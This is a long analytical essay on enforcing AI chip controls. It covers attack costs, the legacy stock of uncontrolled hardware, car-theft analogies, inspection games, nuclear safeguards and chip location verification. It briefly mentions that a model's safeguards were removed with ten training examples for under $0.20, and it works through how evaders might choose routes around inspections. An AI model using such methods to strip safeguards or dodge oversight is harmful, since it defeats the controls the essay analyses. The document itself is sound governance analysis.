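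Some fixed-cost attacks would remain. Anyone who stole the keys used to sign licences could issue as many as they liked and bypass every block at once. A mistake in the design of the blocks or a weakness in the cryptography could have a similar effect. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several types of block, including some that use no cryptography. These measures would make an attack that works on many chips harder to find and limit how far it spread. They can't ensure that attackers always have to pay separately for each chip, so the security of the keys could matter more than the number of blocks.

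The design is also untested. Petrie analyses possible attacks and countermeasures but reports no prototype and no attempt to break one, so nobody yet knows whether disabling a block would cost $2 or $2,000. Chip designers would have to fit the blocks around everything else on the chip, and a faulty block could stop an honest customer's chip from working. Roughly 10 kilobytes of data must also leave the chip when it requests licences. Operators of isolated data centres might object to this because they could not easily check what the data contained.

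### Why attackers ignore most weak links

The weakest-link view assumes that somebody will find and use the weak link. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that this is usually false on the internet. In the standard picture, one defender faces one attacker who keeps trying until something works, so the defender must block every possible attack. But there are too few attackers for each of two billion internet users to face one. Even two million criminals would each have a thousand users to deal with. Herley also argues that if blocking some attacks were no better than blocking none, most users would be victims all the time, because they ignore most security advice.

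In Herley's account, the attacker's need to make a profit protects them. The average gain from an attack, counting failures, must exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Anyone who knew the name could open the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few vulnerable accounts would yield, so the weakness goes unused. They conclude that a mass attacker faces a "sum-of-effort" defence, similar to the total-effort case, in which everyone's protection counts towards the result.

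Some attacks avoid this difficulty because they cost little more to launch against two million people than against one million. Herley calls these attacks scalable, and junk email is an example. Everyone needs protection from scalable attacks, but there are only a few kinds, and they are so visible that they alert defenders and attract competitors. All other attacks require some work on each target, so the attacker has to choose targets well.

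Attackers have difficulty picking out profitable targets when those targets are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other users. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms, where a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. In another of his examples, one user in 100,000 is profitable and one attack in ten must succeed. An attacker using his illustrative screening method would then reach fewer than 1 per cent of the profitable targets. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he says that attackers who work on one victim at a time need wealth to be both visible and concentrated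 in a few people.

Herley suggests two defences that would also suit hardware. One is to make each target more expensive to attack, for instance by charging a small fee for every email. Making attackers defeat chips one at a time applies the same principle. The other is to create decoys, such as fake bank accounts that waste a criminal's effort. Undercover sellers could likewise waste the effort of people looking for uncontrolled chips, who would have trouble telling a corrupt dealer from an investigator.

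### Old attacks reused for years

Records of real attacks suggest that criminals economise on effort in the way Herley describes. Allodi and Massacci, in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, studied attacks on more than a million computers running Symantec security software between July 2009 and July 2012. They checked whether pairs of attacks on the same computer exploited the same vulnerability. A repeat remained more likely than an attack on a different vulnerability until about 800 days after the first attack. After 1,000 days, the old vulnerability still accounted for about 20 per cent of the later attacks.

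The median time before attackers tried a different vulnerability was 454 days for browser plug-ins, 214 for Internet Explorer and 117 for server software. Allodi and Massacci expected this order, because owners rarely updated plug-ins at the time but maintained servers carefully. A new exploit takes work to develop and gains the attacker nothing if it reaches only machines that the old one already reaches. Attackers therefore tend to wait until updates have made the old exploit unprofitable.

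*The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, developed the theory further and tested it on about 2.5 million records of attack pairs. Attackers generally made heavy use of only one exploit for each version of a program. The clear exception was Internet Explorer 7, for which they used two. This fits the theory because the code for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the other, so it took almost no work to make.

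There is strong evidence that old attacks persist, but weaker evidence about why. The simplest version of Allodi and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The researchers also can't tell which attacks came from the same person. Some repeats may have come from malicious programs that kept spreading long after anyone had made a decision about them, which would look in the data like attackers reusing old attacks to save effort or money.

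### Attackers with a single goal

These findings should apply fairly well to people who would make a business of evading hardware controls, such as dealers in unlocked chips. A dealer needs a method that works repeatedly at a profit, and a regime could ruin the business without closing every gap. The dealer's customers may be quite different. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money, and he accepts in the abstract of *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* that blocking every attack is "appropriate in high-assurance settings". Allodi and Massacci leave out what they call dedicated attackers, who target one particular system, because these attackers' motives are hard to predict and there is little data on them.

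Schechter and Smith explain why terrorists and business competitors behave differently from thieves. Terrorists benefit from damage even if they take nothing, and they are likely to think they have less to lose if caught. A business competitor may care about only one organisation, so it doesn't need to spread the cost of an exploit over many victims. That makes it worthwhile to look for weaknesses specific to that organisation, such as how it sets up its systems or manages its staff.

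Someone who wants banned computing power also has an easier task than Herley's criminal, who must repeatedly pick out a few profitable victims from a population of millions and then turn stolen access into money. An attacker on a hardware regime needs only one working route, the main kinds of route are well known, and the attacker wants the computing power itself, so there is no need to convert it into money.

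Whether the search is worth its cost depends on scale. Suppose the regime covers new and old chips, so that the cheapest known route is a bribe of 25 per lot of computing power. One of 20 suppliers would sell uncontrolled chips for 12 per lot, but attackers don't know which one. Checking a supplier costs 2, and finding the right one takes 10.5 checks on average, so the search costs 21 on average. An attacker who wants one lot would expect to pay 33 by searching, so they will pay the bribe instead and the weakest link will go unused, as Herley would predict. An attacker who wants ten lots will search, because bribes would cost 250, while searching and buying from the supplier would cost 141 on average and 160 at worst. Cheaper searching, perhaps by an AI system that could vet suppliers automatically, would make it worthwhile for small buyers too.

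C* is therefore the right measure for attackers who know the routes or can afford to look for them. For other attackers, the relevant figure is the cost of the cheapest route they know, which may be much higher. The cost-raising view is stronger for small, poorly informed attackers, and the weakest-link view is stronger for large, determined ones.

A regulator also should not count on years of delay before attackers change their methods. Böhme and Moore note that British card criminals, who were also after money, soon switched routes, and Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that criminals who attacked chip-and-PIN cards updated their methods rapidly. This is compatible with Symantec's records, in which attackers kept using old exploits because many computers were still vulnerable to them, whereas chip and PIN made an established crime much harder within a short time. A hardware mandate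 would do the same to anyone relying on new chips, so the card criminals are probably the better guide to how quickly attackers would respond.

The regime cannot exclude an attacker rich enough to pay for any route. A government that could spend 1,000 in the worked example could build its own chip factory for 500, so the regime would only delay it or make it spend more. Of the 100 attackers counted, the 70 excluded by full coverage of new and old chips are the poorest. If each of the other 30 were ten times as likely as each of those 70 to achieve the forbidden result, excluding the 70 would prevent only 19 per cent of the expected successes. The share would be higher if fear of retaliation already held back some of the governments among the 30, because that fear is unlikely to restrain a small group that expects to stay anonymous.

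## The stock of old hardware outside the regime

In the worked example, nothing the authorities do to new chips can raise C* above the price of old ones. Gomes accepts that chips without controls would go on working for years, leaving much of the world's computing power outside the regime during that time. He calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". In his view, a regime only has to govern new computing power, because the uncovered share of the total will then shrink by itself. He cites as precedents the removal of lead from petrol and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer. Both allowed a transition of several years while holding new production to stricter standards.

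### How quickly the uncovered share shrinks

Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has the controls and no existing chip does. Total computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, and a fraction s of the old capacity survives each year. After t years, the old chips still provide s^t of the original capacity, while the total has grown to g^t times the original. The legacy share is therefore

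(s/g)^t

Suppose total capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 each year (g = 2.3) and 90 per cent of the old capacity survives each year (s = 0.9). The legacy share falls to 39 per cent after one year, 15 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. Gomes is right that the share shrinks, and it could shrink fast, but it shrinks mainly because total capacity has grown twelvefold. After three years, 73 per cent of the old capacity still works.

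| Yearly growth in total capacity (g) | Old capacity surviving each year (s) | Legacy share after 3 years | Old capacity still working after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 15% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 22% | 73% |
| 2.3 | 0.8 | 4% | 51% |
| 2.3 | 0.9 | 6% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1% | 73% |

Faster growth makes the share much smaller but leaves the amount of old hardware unchanged.

The survival rate, s, is easy to underestimate because data-centre operators may replace working chips early with newer ones that use less power. Energy efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, according to figures that Gomes quotes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, so after three years new hardware would do about 2.7 times as much work for the same electricity. But someone who buys a retired chip for a single banned project can accept the higher power bill, so s should count all working chips, including those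 their first owners no longer use. The formula also assumes steady losses. If most chips failed at about the same age, the old stock would hardly shrink for several years and would then fall rapidly.

Gomes's argument also depends on the controls reaching all new chips. Suppose that a fraction q of new capacity lacks them, perhaps because it comes from factories outside the regime. The uncovered share is then

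q + (1 − q)(s/g)^t

If q is 5 per cent, the uncovered share is 11 per cent after three years instead of 6, and it never drops below 5 per cent. By then the amount of uncovered capacity is 30 per cent larger than when the mandate began, because 5 per cent of a fast-growing total soon exceeds the capacity lost as old chips wear out.

### What the surviving chips can do

An attacker needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever share of the world's total that represents. The amount needed for a given result also falls over time as developers find more efficient methods. If it falls by a factor f each year, the number of such projects that the old chips can support changes by a factor of

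(sf)^t

With s = 0.9 and f = 3, the figure after three years is about 20. Old chips that could originally train one model of a given ability could then train about 20 in the same time, even though their share of world capacity has fallen to 6 per cent.

The growth factor g does not appear in this formula, so building more controlled chips does not reduce the number. The number falls only if old chips wear out faster than the computing requirement shrinks. If 10 per cent of old capacity disappears each year, the old stock still becomes more useful to attackers when the requirement falls by even slightly more than 10 per cent a year.

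| Yearly fall in computing needed (f) | Projects supported after 3 years if 90% of old capacity survives each year | Projects supported after 3 years if 50% survives each year |
|---|---|---|
| No fall (1) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 20 | 3.4 |
| 9-fold | 531 | 91 |

The table sets the starting number of projects to 1. The result depends far more on f than on any plausible error in the survival rate.

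The price figures Gomes quotes are an uncertain guide to f, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, and so may fall much faster than the amount of computing. According to the Stanford index, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found that such prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The index estimates that hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, which would account for a factor of only 1.4 in the 19-fold annual drop. That leaves a factor of about 13 for better methods, thinner profit margins and everything else.

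These figures also cover only running finished models. Gomes says the most dramatic savings have come from running models rather than training them, so f is probably a good deal lower for training. But it would have to be very low to stay under the break-even point of about 1.1.

Whether a regulator should watch the share or the absolute stock depends on which danger it wants to prevent. The share is a reasonable guide if the aim is to stop a secret project from matching the most advanced developers. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs more than quadrupled each year over the previous decade. If that growth continued and old chips lost a tenth of their capacity each year, a legacy stock big enough for 100 frontier training runs would support only about one after three years. Better methods would help both the secret project and its lawful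 competitors.

The absolute stock matters if the danger is a fixed capability, such as useful help with making a biological weapon. A model that can give such help remains dangerous when better models appear. Gomes's precedents are weak support in this case. The damage from leaded petrol depended on how much of it people burned, so it fell as they used less, and old refrigerators did not become 20 times as harmful in three years.

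Falling requirements also weaken the protection scarcity provides. In the earlier example, the old chips could supply only 20 of the 100 attackers, and competition for them limited the number able to act to 30. If the number of projects the same chips could supply grew 2.7-fold each year, there would be enough chips for 54 attackers after one year and, after two years, for all 70 who could pay the basic price, even if nothing else changed.

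### The cost of waiting

O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay could greatly reduce the value of hardware controls, because manufacturers are making chips without them in growing numbers. In the formula, each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock at any later date by g/s, which is about 2.6 with the illustrative rates. CNAS expected firms to need 18 months to four years to harden their chips. Waiting that long would leave 4 to 43 times as much legacy capacity as acting at once.

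A weak control that is ready now may therefore do more good than a strong one that arrives in three years, because the delay would make the legacy stock 17 times as large. O'Gara and colleagues consider approaches that need major changes to chip design less promising, since these could take several years to reach production. This counts against Petrie's scattered security blocks, even if they resist tampering well. O'Gara and colleagues especially value methods that engineers could add to chips already in use, and Gomes notes that some functions of the FlexHEG design might be suitable for this.

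Retrofitting would reduce the stock directly, but the gain would not last. If engineers added controls to 90 per cent of old chips, the number of projects that the rest could support after three years would fall from 20 to 2. With s = 0.9 and f = 3, it would return to 20 a little over two years later. Finding the chips might be easier than it sounds, at least at first. According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes quotes, roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China. The two governments could reach most of it by acting together, but they would miss chips that owners had already sold or moved to smaller sites.

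### Models that run on cheap devices

For some uses, the stock of old hardware includes far more than data-centre chips. Omohundro, who wants proof-gated hardware, conceded in 2024 that Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that anyone can download, could run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a $90 single-board computer. He thought the world would be safer with tight controls on AI chips and data centres and no surplus of computing power already in circulation, but said this no longer appeared possible. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and Llama 3.1 8B was much less capable than the leading systems of its day. Even so, to control every machine that can run a useful model, a regime would have to cover computers as cheap as the Raspberry Pi.

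Gomes makes a similar point about the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026, which people could download in compressed versions and run on their own machines. Altering such models can also take so little computing that no plausible limit on the number of old chips would prevent it. In one experiment he cites, researchers compromised a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of computing become less effective as training requirements fall, even on hardware with working controls. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If requirements fell threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched after three years with about 4 × 10^23, well below the threshold. Gomes's proposal for signed records of large training runs has the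 same weakness unless regulators keep lowering the threshold, which would subject more and more ordinary users to the rules.

Omohundro proposes protecting the systems that a dangerous AI might attack. Power grids, communications networks and similar infrastructure would reject any instruction that came without a proof that it obeyed the rules. This would make uncontrolled chips less dangerous, but the infrastructure also contains old hardware. He expects this older equipment to be vulnerable during the transition, and he doubts that society will replace its insecure controllers until a major disaster forces it to.

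### Steering locks on all cars or only on new ones

Cars provide the closest natural experiment, because West Germany and Britain introduced similar anti-theft devices with different rules for old vehicles. In July 1961, West Germany began to require an anti-theft device on all new cars and on new motorcycles that could reach 25 kilometres an hour. Owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to comply. Manufacturers chose the steering lock, which stops anyone without the key from turning the wheel. British manufacturers agreed with the government to fit similar locks to new models from January 1970 and to all new cars from January 1971. The agreement did not cover cars already on the road.

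Webb (1994) reports in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that West German police recorded 20 per cent fewer motor vehicle thefts in 1963 than in 1960, and that the number stayed at about that level until the end of the decade. An earlier evaluation reported a 63 per cent fall in car thefts, but it mistakenly included motorcycles in the 1960 figure and not in the 1963 figure. Nobody knows how far car theft alone fell in the first two years. From 1963 to the end of the 1970s, however, the theft rate for cars and other vehicles with at least four wheels continued to decline.

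Thieves increasingly took mopeds and motorcycles, which accounted for 70 per cent of West German vehicle thefts by 1980. This may have been displacement, since the slowest mopeds were exempt. The locks may also have worked badly on two-wheeled vehicles, which a thief can lift or wheel away. When a helmet law led to fewer motorcycle thefts in the 1980s, thieves did not return to cars. Webb takes this as evidence that protecting all cars within a short period had broken the habit of stealing them.

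The British results were much worse at first. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, used a sample from London's Metropolitan Police District to examine whether the locks reduced theft or merely moved it. Webb reports the main results of the original 1976 Home Office evaluation. New cars made up 20.9 per cent of the stolen vehicles in the sample in 1969, before the agreement, and 5.1 per cent in 1973. The locks worked well on the cars that had them, but over the same period the risk to older cars without locks nearly doubled, and vehicle thefts across the country rose by 42 per cent.

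Only 37 per cent of London's cars had steering locks in 1973. The researchers expected the proportion to reach 81 per cent by 1980 and casual thefts to begin falling then. Vehicle thefts kept rising, but more slowly. In England and Wales, they rose from 169 per 10,000 vehicles in 1980 to 204 in 1990, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled, from 154 to 319. The rise in thefts from inside vehicles is an imperfect measure of what would have happened without locks, because some of it came from victims reporting more thefts to the police and from the spread of car stereos. A growing proportion of stolen vehicles were also never returned to their owners, which suggests that the locks discouraged joyriders more than professionals.

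American manufacturers also fitted the locks only to new cars, from 1969. In a 1974 FBI survey, cars with locks made up nearly 58 per cent of cars on the road but only 45 per cent of those stolen, so a car with a lock was about 40 per cent less likely to be stolen than one without. But older cars can be more at risk for other reasons, such as their owners being less likely to have a garage, and the survey had no figures from before the locks were introduced.

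Sources disagree on how long the benefit lasted. According to an editor's note to a reprint of Webb, the locks were successful in Germany for nearly forty years. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for the British Home Office, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) conclude that steering locks seem to have held thieves back for only a limited period.

### Engine immobilisers

A later European rule allows a better test of a mandate that covers only new products. From October 1998, every new car sold in the European Union had to have an electronic immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the key. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses Dutch records of thefts of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers made the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so the study could separate the immobiliser's effect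 from those of car age, model and the general trend in crime, which the steering-lock studies could not do.

On average, thieves took 3.89 of every 1,000 cars a year in the groups without a standard immobiliser and 1.87 in the groups with one. After statistical adjustments, the rate with immobilisers was still about 50 per cent lower. Part of this difference came from displacement. The theft rate for older cars rose by an estimated 30 per cent once protected cars of the same model were on the market, though this estimate is imprecise. The working paper put the net reduction in theft at 46 to 50 per cent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), lowered it to 40 per cent after allowing for displacement.

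The working paper calculates that preventing one theft meant fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all. It cites an estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about €6,600, so the policy was good value even though it left millions of old cars unprotected.

The effect differed greatly between types of car. The device roughly halved thefts of small, cheap models. For large executive cars, which had been the most popular targets, the estimated reduction was about 15 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that the device deterred joyriders looking for an easy car more than it deterred professionals. Thieves took about ten years to find a technical way round it, and the method required preparation and specialist knowledge.

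Morgan and colleagues find that immobilisers had to become widespread before they reliably reduced vehicle theft. They estimate when half of all vehicles in each of seven countries had immobilisers, and compare recorded thefts in the five years before and after that point.

| Country | Year when half of vehicles had immobilisers | Change in thefts, previous five years | Change in thefts, next five years |
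|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts fell sharply in all seven countries once half of vehicles had an immobiliser, including the two that reached that level six years later. Before that point, trends varied widely. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001, and Morgan and colleagues say that displacement can cancel the gains for years while many vehicles remain unprotected. Immobilisers caused only part of the decline. Thefts in England and Wales began to fall in 1993, when fewer than one car in twenty had one, and Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the total fall there to immobilisers.

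### From cars to chips

The car studies support Gomes's claim that a mandate for new products can reduce total harm while old products remain in use, even when some offenders switch to the old ones. They also suggest that the benefit may take years to appear, and that an early evaluation, like the British one of 1976, could make a useful policy look like a failure.

But the number of London cars without steering locks fell almost as fast as their share of all cars, which would not happen with uncovered chips. Between 1970 and 1973, the share without locks dropped from nearly 100 to 63 per cent. If the number of cars in London grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the national average that Webb reports, the number without locks fell by about a third. In the chip example, the uncovered share falls by 94 per cent in three years but the stock falls by only 27 per cent. An attacker could still draw on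 most of the old chips and do much more with each than before, whereas a car thief in the 1970s had fewer easy targets every year and gained no more from each. The fall in thefts after half of vehicles had immobilisers is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall in dangerous AI projects once half of computing capacity has controls.

For a fixed danger, the West German rule is the better model because it covered existing vehicles as well as new ones. Morgan and colleagues believe that a law requiring immobilisers on all vehicles might have prevented more crime. Voluntary retrofitting achieved little. In a 2005 Dutch survey, almost 90 per cent of car owners had added no security device. Morgan and colleagues found many owners fitting immobilisers to older cars only in Western Australia, where the government paid large subsidies and, a few years later, made the device compulsory because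 too few people had taken up the subsidies. Car owners had good reason to want protection from thieves, but the owner of an old chip may be the very person the controls are meant to stop, so a voluntary scheme would probably miss the chips that matter most.

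## Detection on the routes that remain open

Closing a route can be worthwhile even if every attacker moves to another one, as long as the move makes them easier to catch. Inspectors who no longer have to watch the closed route can spend more time on the open ones. How much this helps depends on what else travels on the open routes and what inspectors can see there.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with a model called an inspection game, in which an inspector without enough time to check everything faces an evader who wants to break a rule unnoticed. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed an early version at the RAND Corporation in 1962, with arms-control agreements in mind. In the simplest case, the inspector can watch only one of two equally busy routes. If either side always chose the same route, the other could take advantage of it, so both do best to choose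 at random with equal probability, and the inspector then catches the evader half the time.

Routes usually differ in how much traffic they carry. Suppose one carries 1,000 shipments a year and the other 4,000, and the inspector can open 500. Dividing the inspections equally would cover 25 per cent of shipments on the quiet route but about 6 per cent on the busy one, so the evader would choose the busy one. The inspector does best with 100 inspections on the quiet route and 400 on the busy one, which makes the chance of inspection 10 per cent on both. The evader should use the busy route four times out of five, because using it every time would let the inspector move all 500 inspections there and raise the chance to 12.5 per cent. The inspector must also pick shipments at random within each route, because an evader who can predict which ones will be opened can avoid inspection.

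The risk of detection adds to the cost of a route like any other obstacle. If inspectors catch an attacker with probability p, and the attacker then loses J, the route costs pJ more on average. In the earlier example, with controls on new chips only, buying old chips costs 14 and bribing an intermediary costs 25. If J is 50, a 10 per cent chance of detection when buying old chips adds 5 and raises C* to 19. A 50 per cent chance raises the cost of old chips to 39, but C* rises only to 25 because attackers turn to bribery. Raising the chance of detection above 22 per cent therefore doesn't increase C* unless inspectors watch the intermediaries too.

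### A worked example with five routes

Suppose an inspector can open 500 shipments a year across five routes that each carry 1,000. Any one shipment has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. If an evader sends ten illicit shipments, the inspector has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of opening at least one. Now suppose new controls make inspection unnecessary on four of the routes, so all 500 inspections can go to the fifth.

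| Where the inspector has to look | Shipments there | Chance of inspection for each | Chance of opening at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five routes | 5,000 | 10% | 65% |
| Fifth route, traffic unchanged | 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Fifth route, after honest traffic has moved there too | 5,000 | 10% | 65% |
| Fifth route, if it is a very busy one | 20,000 | 2.5% | 22% |

Closing four routes makes detection almost certain in the second row but no more likely in the third, because the honest traffic differs. An inspector benefits when controls clear lawful shipments on the four routes, since nobody then has to inspect them. If the controls only make those routes unattractive, honest traders may move to the fifth route along with the evader, and he may be as hard to find among them as he was before. If that route is very busy, he is less likely to be caught than he was before the closures.

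The 99.9 per cent also depends on his making ten attempts. An evader who needs only one shipment gets through half the time.

Inspectors also need access. If one country on the fifth route refuses to admit them, and the evader can send everything through it, the chance of detection there is zero however many inspections they carry out elsewhere.

And opening a shipment is useful only if the inspector recognises what is inside. If an inspection reveals a violation with probability r, the chance of catching at least one of m illicit shipments, with I inspections among N shipments, is about

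1 − (1 − rI/N)^m

With r at 10 per cent, the 99.9 per cent in the second row falls to 40.

A customs officer can compare a chip's serial number with a list, but it is much harder to tell what a data centre is computing. Ansari (2026) reviews the evidence in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In one set of tests, software that monitored power use, network traffic and processor activity distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested such software on deliberately disguised work, and it is less accurate when a developer divides the training among several providers. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

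Even a tool with 95 per cent accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if forbidden training runs were rare. Suppose a tool could do the harder task of identifying these runs, and correctly classified 95 per cent of both forbidden and lawful jobs. If one job in 1,000 was forbidden, about 53 of every 54 alarms would be false.

Inspectors can improve their odds of finding smuggled chips if they know where to look. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Smugglers who don't know which shipments contain a tracker have to treat all of them as risky.

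### How nuclear inspectors rank the routes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has the most developed method for dividing limited effort among many routes. Its analysts apply the method, called acquisition path analysis, country by country.

Analysts begin by listing every technically plausible path by which a country could obtain enough material for a bomb. The country might take plutonium or enriched uranium from a site it has declared to the agency, misuse a declared site to make more, build a hidden plant, or import material in secret. A path can combine several of these. The analysts then estimate how long each path would take and how difficult it would be, given the country's existing plants and expertise. Highly enriched uranium from a declared store could be ready for use within weeks, while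 a country with no enrichment industry might need many years to build a hidden plant. The agency then sets detection goals for the steps on each path and decides how to meet them, for instance with inspections, cameras, seals, environmental samples or satellite images.

Quick paths need more frequent checks, partly because they leave time for fewer of them. The agency's traditional goal was to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but it allowed a year for low-enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich further. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a path in each quarterly check, they have an 83 per cent chance of detecting one that takes two years, because they can check eight times, but only a 20 per cent chance of detecting one that takes three months.

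Breaking paths into steps also shows which steps several paths share. A hidden enrichment plant needs uranium whether the country builds the plant or buys it, so watching uranium supplies covers both possibilities. The electricity rule in the earlier example similarly raised the cost of every route at once.

Russia and several other countries objected when the agency was extending this kind of planning in the early 2010s. They feared that analysts' opinions, or intelligence from rival governments, would determine which countries were inspected most. The agency replied that it analyses countries' technical capabilities, not their intentions. This answers the charge of political bias better than the charge of subjectivity, because two competent analysts can disagree about how long a hidden plant would take to build. The agency has since revised the method, partly to make results more consistent.

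Iraq's nuclear programme showed that thorough checks on one route may reveal nothing about another. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly examined Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Its main response, the Additional Protocol of 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

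Detecting a violation may also fail to stop it. In 1992, inspectors found evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspect sites the following year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Ansari thinks AI hardware should meet a standard similar to that of nuclear verification, in which tampering leaves evidence, because tamper-proof hardware is too much to expect. Inspectors of AI chips would also have some advantages, since large data centres are hard to hide and a few companies make most of the chips. But millions of lawful buyers use the same chips as evaders, and until recently nobody had a routine way to check where the chips went.

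### Location verification for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A common way around the restrictions is to import chips lawfully into a third country and then send them on to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after it leaves the United States, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

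Location verification is meant to fill this gap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, which uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which contains a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

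In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it, or 1,500 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China. The test is much stricter near the border. To pass it, a chip in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from China, would have to answer a local server in about a millisecond.

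A slow reply proves little, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. The method can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is in China. CNAS (2025) therefore recommended software that would let owners prove their chips were outside the country. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, accepts that timing is much less precise than GPS but considers it precise enough for export controls and harder to falsify. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It also recommends a central register of chips, which would link each missing chip to the firm that bought it.

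The main benefit may be a shorter list of chips to check in person. In a hypothetical country that has imported 100,000 chips, smugglers have moved 2,000 of them to China, and inspectors can ask owners to produce 500. None of the smuggled chips gives a satisfactory reply, but neither do some that were not smuggled, because they are switched off, faulty or not enrolled.

| Honest chips that prove their location | Chips left to check | Chance of inspection for each smuggled chip | Smuggled chips missed by their owners in 500 inspections |
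|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 50% | 51,000 | 1% | 20 |
| 95% | 6,900 | 7% | 145 |
| 99% | 2,980 | 17% | 336 |

Location verification thus removes honest traffic from the inspectors' workload, as the five-route example required. But most of the gain comes only when nearly all honest owners take part. With half of them enrolled, the inspectors find twice as many missing chips as before, and with 95 per cent enrolled they find more than 14 times as many.

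Two policy studies recommend a combination of this kind. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first and following up anomalies with video or site inspections, although it warns that owners could stage a video or fake it with AI. A cost-benefit analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarised on CSET's *export controls* page, finds such checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and concludes that the best system would probably add a few inspections.

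### What the checks would miss

The checks would not detect old chips without the necessary software or chips from manufacturers outside the scheme. If a chip stops reporting, that is a sign that something may be wrong, but it doesn't show where the chip has gone. IAPS notes that the checks also offer little visibility during shipping and storage, when diversion can take place, because they work only on a running chip. By the time a chip is overdue to report, the company that imported it may no longer exist. Transformer reports that smugglers often use shell companies that disappear after sending the chips on.

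Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret keys, which would undermine the proof of identity. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in the hardware. In small tests, their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but it would have to work on very large numbers of chips to be useful.

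A chip can also serve a forbidden user without leaving its permitted location. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, and a location check on those data centres would not reveal this. To detect it, the authorities have to know who the customers are. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to several countries where this renting takes place.

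### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and by early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. The original version, summarised in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on advanced chips before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would therefore have come under the rule only when its owner declared a new transfer, which a smuggler would not do.

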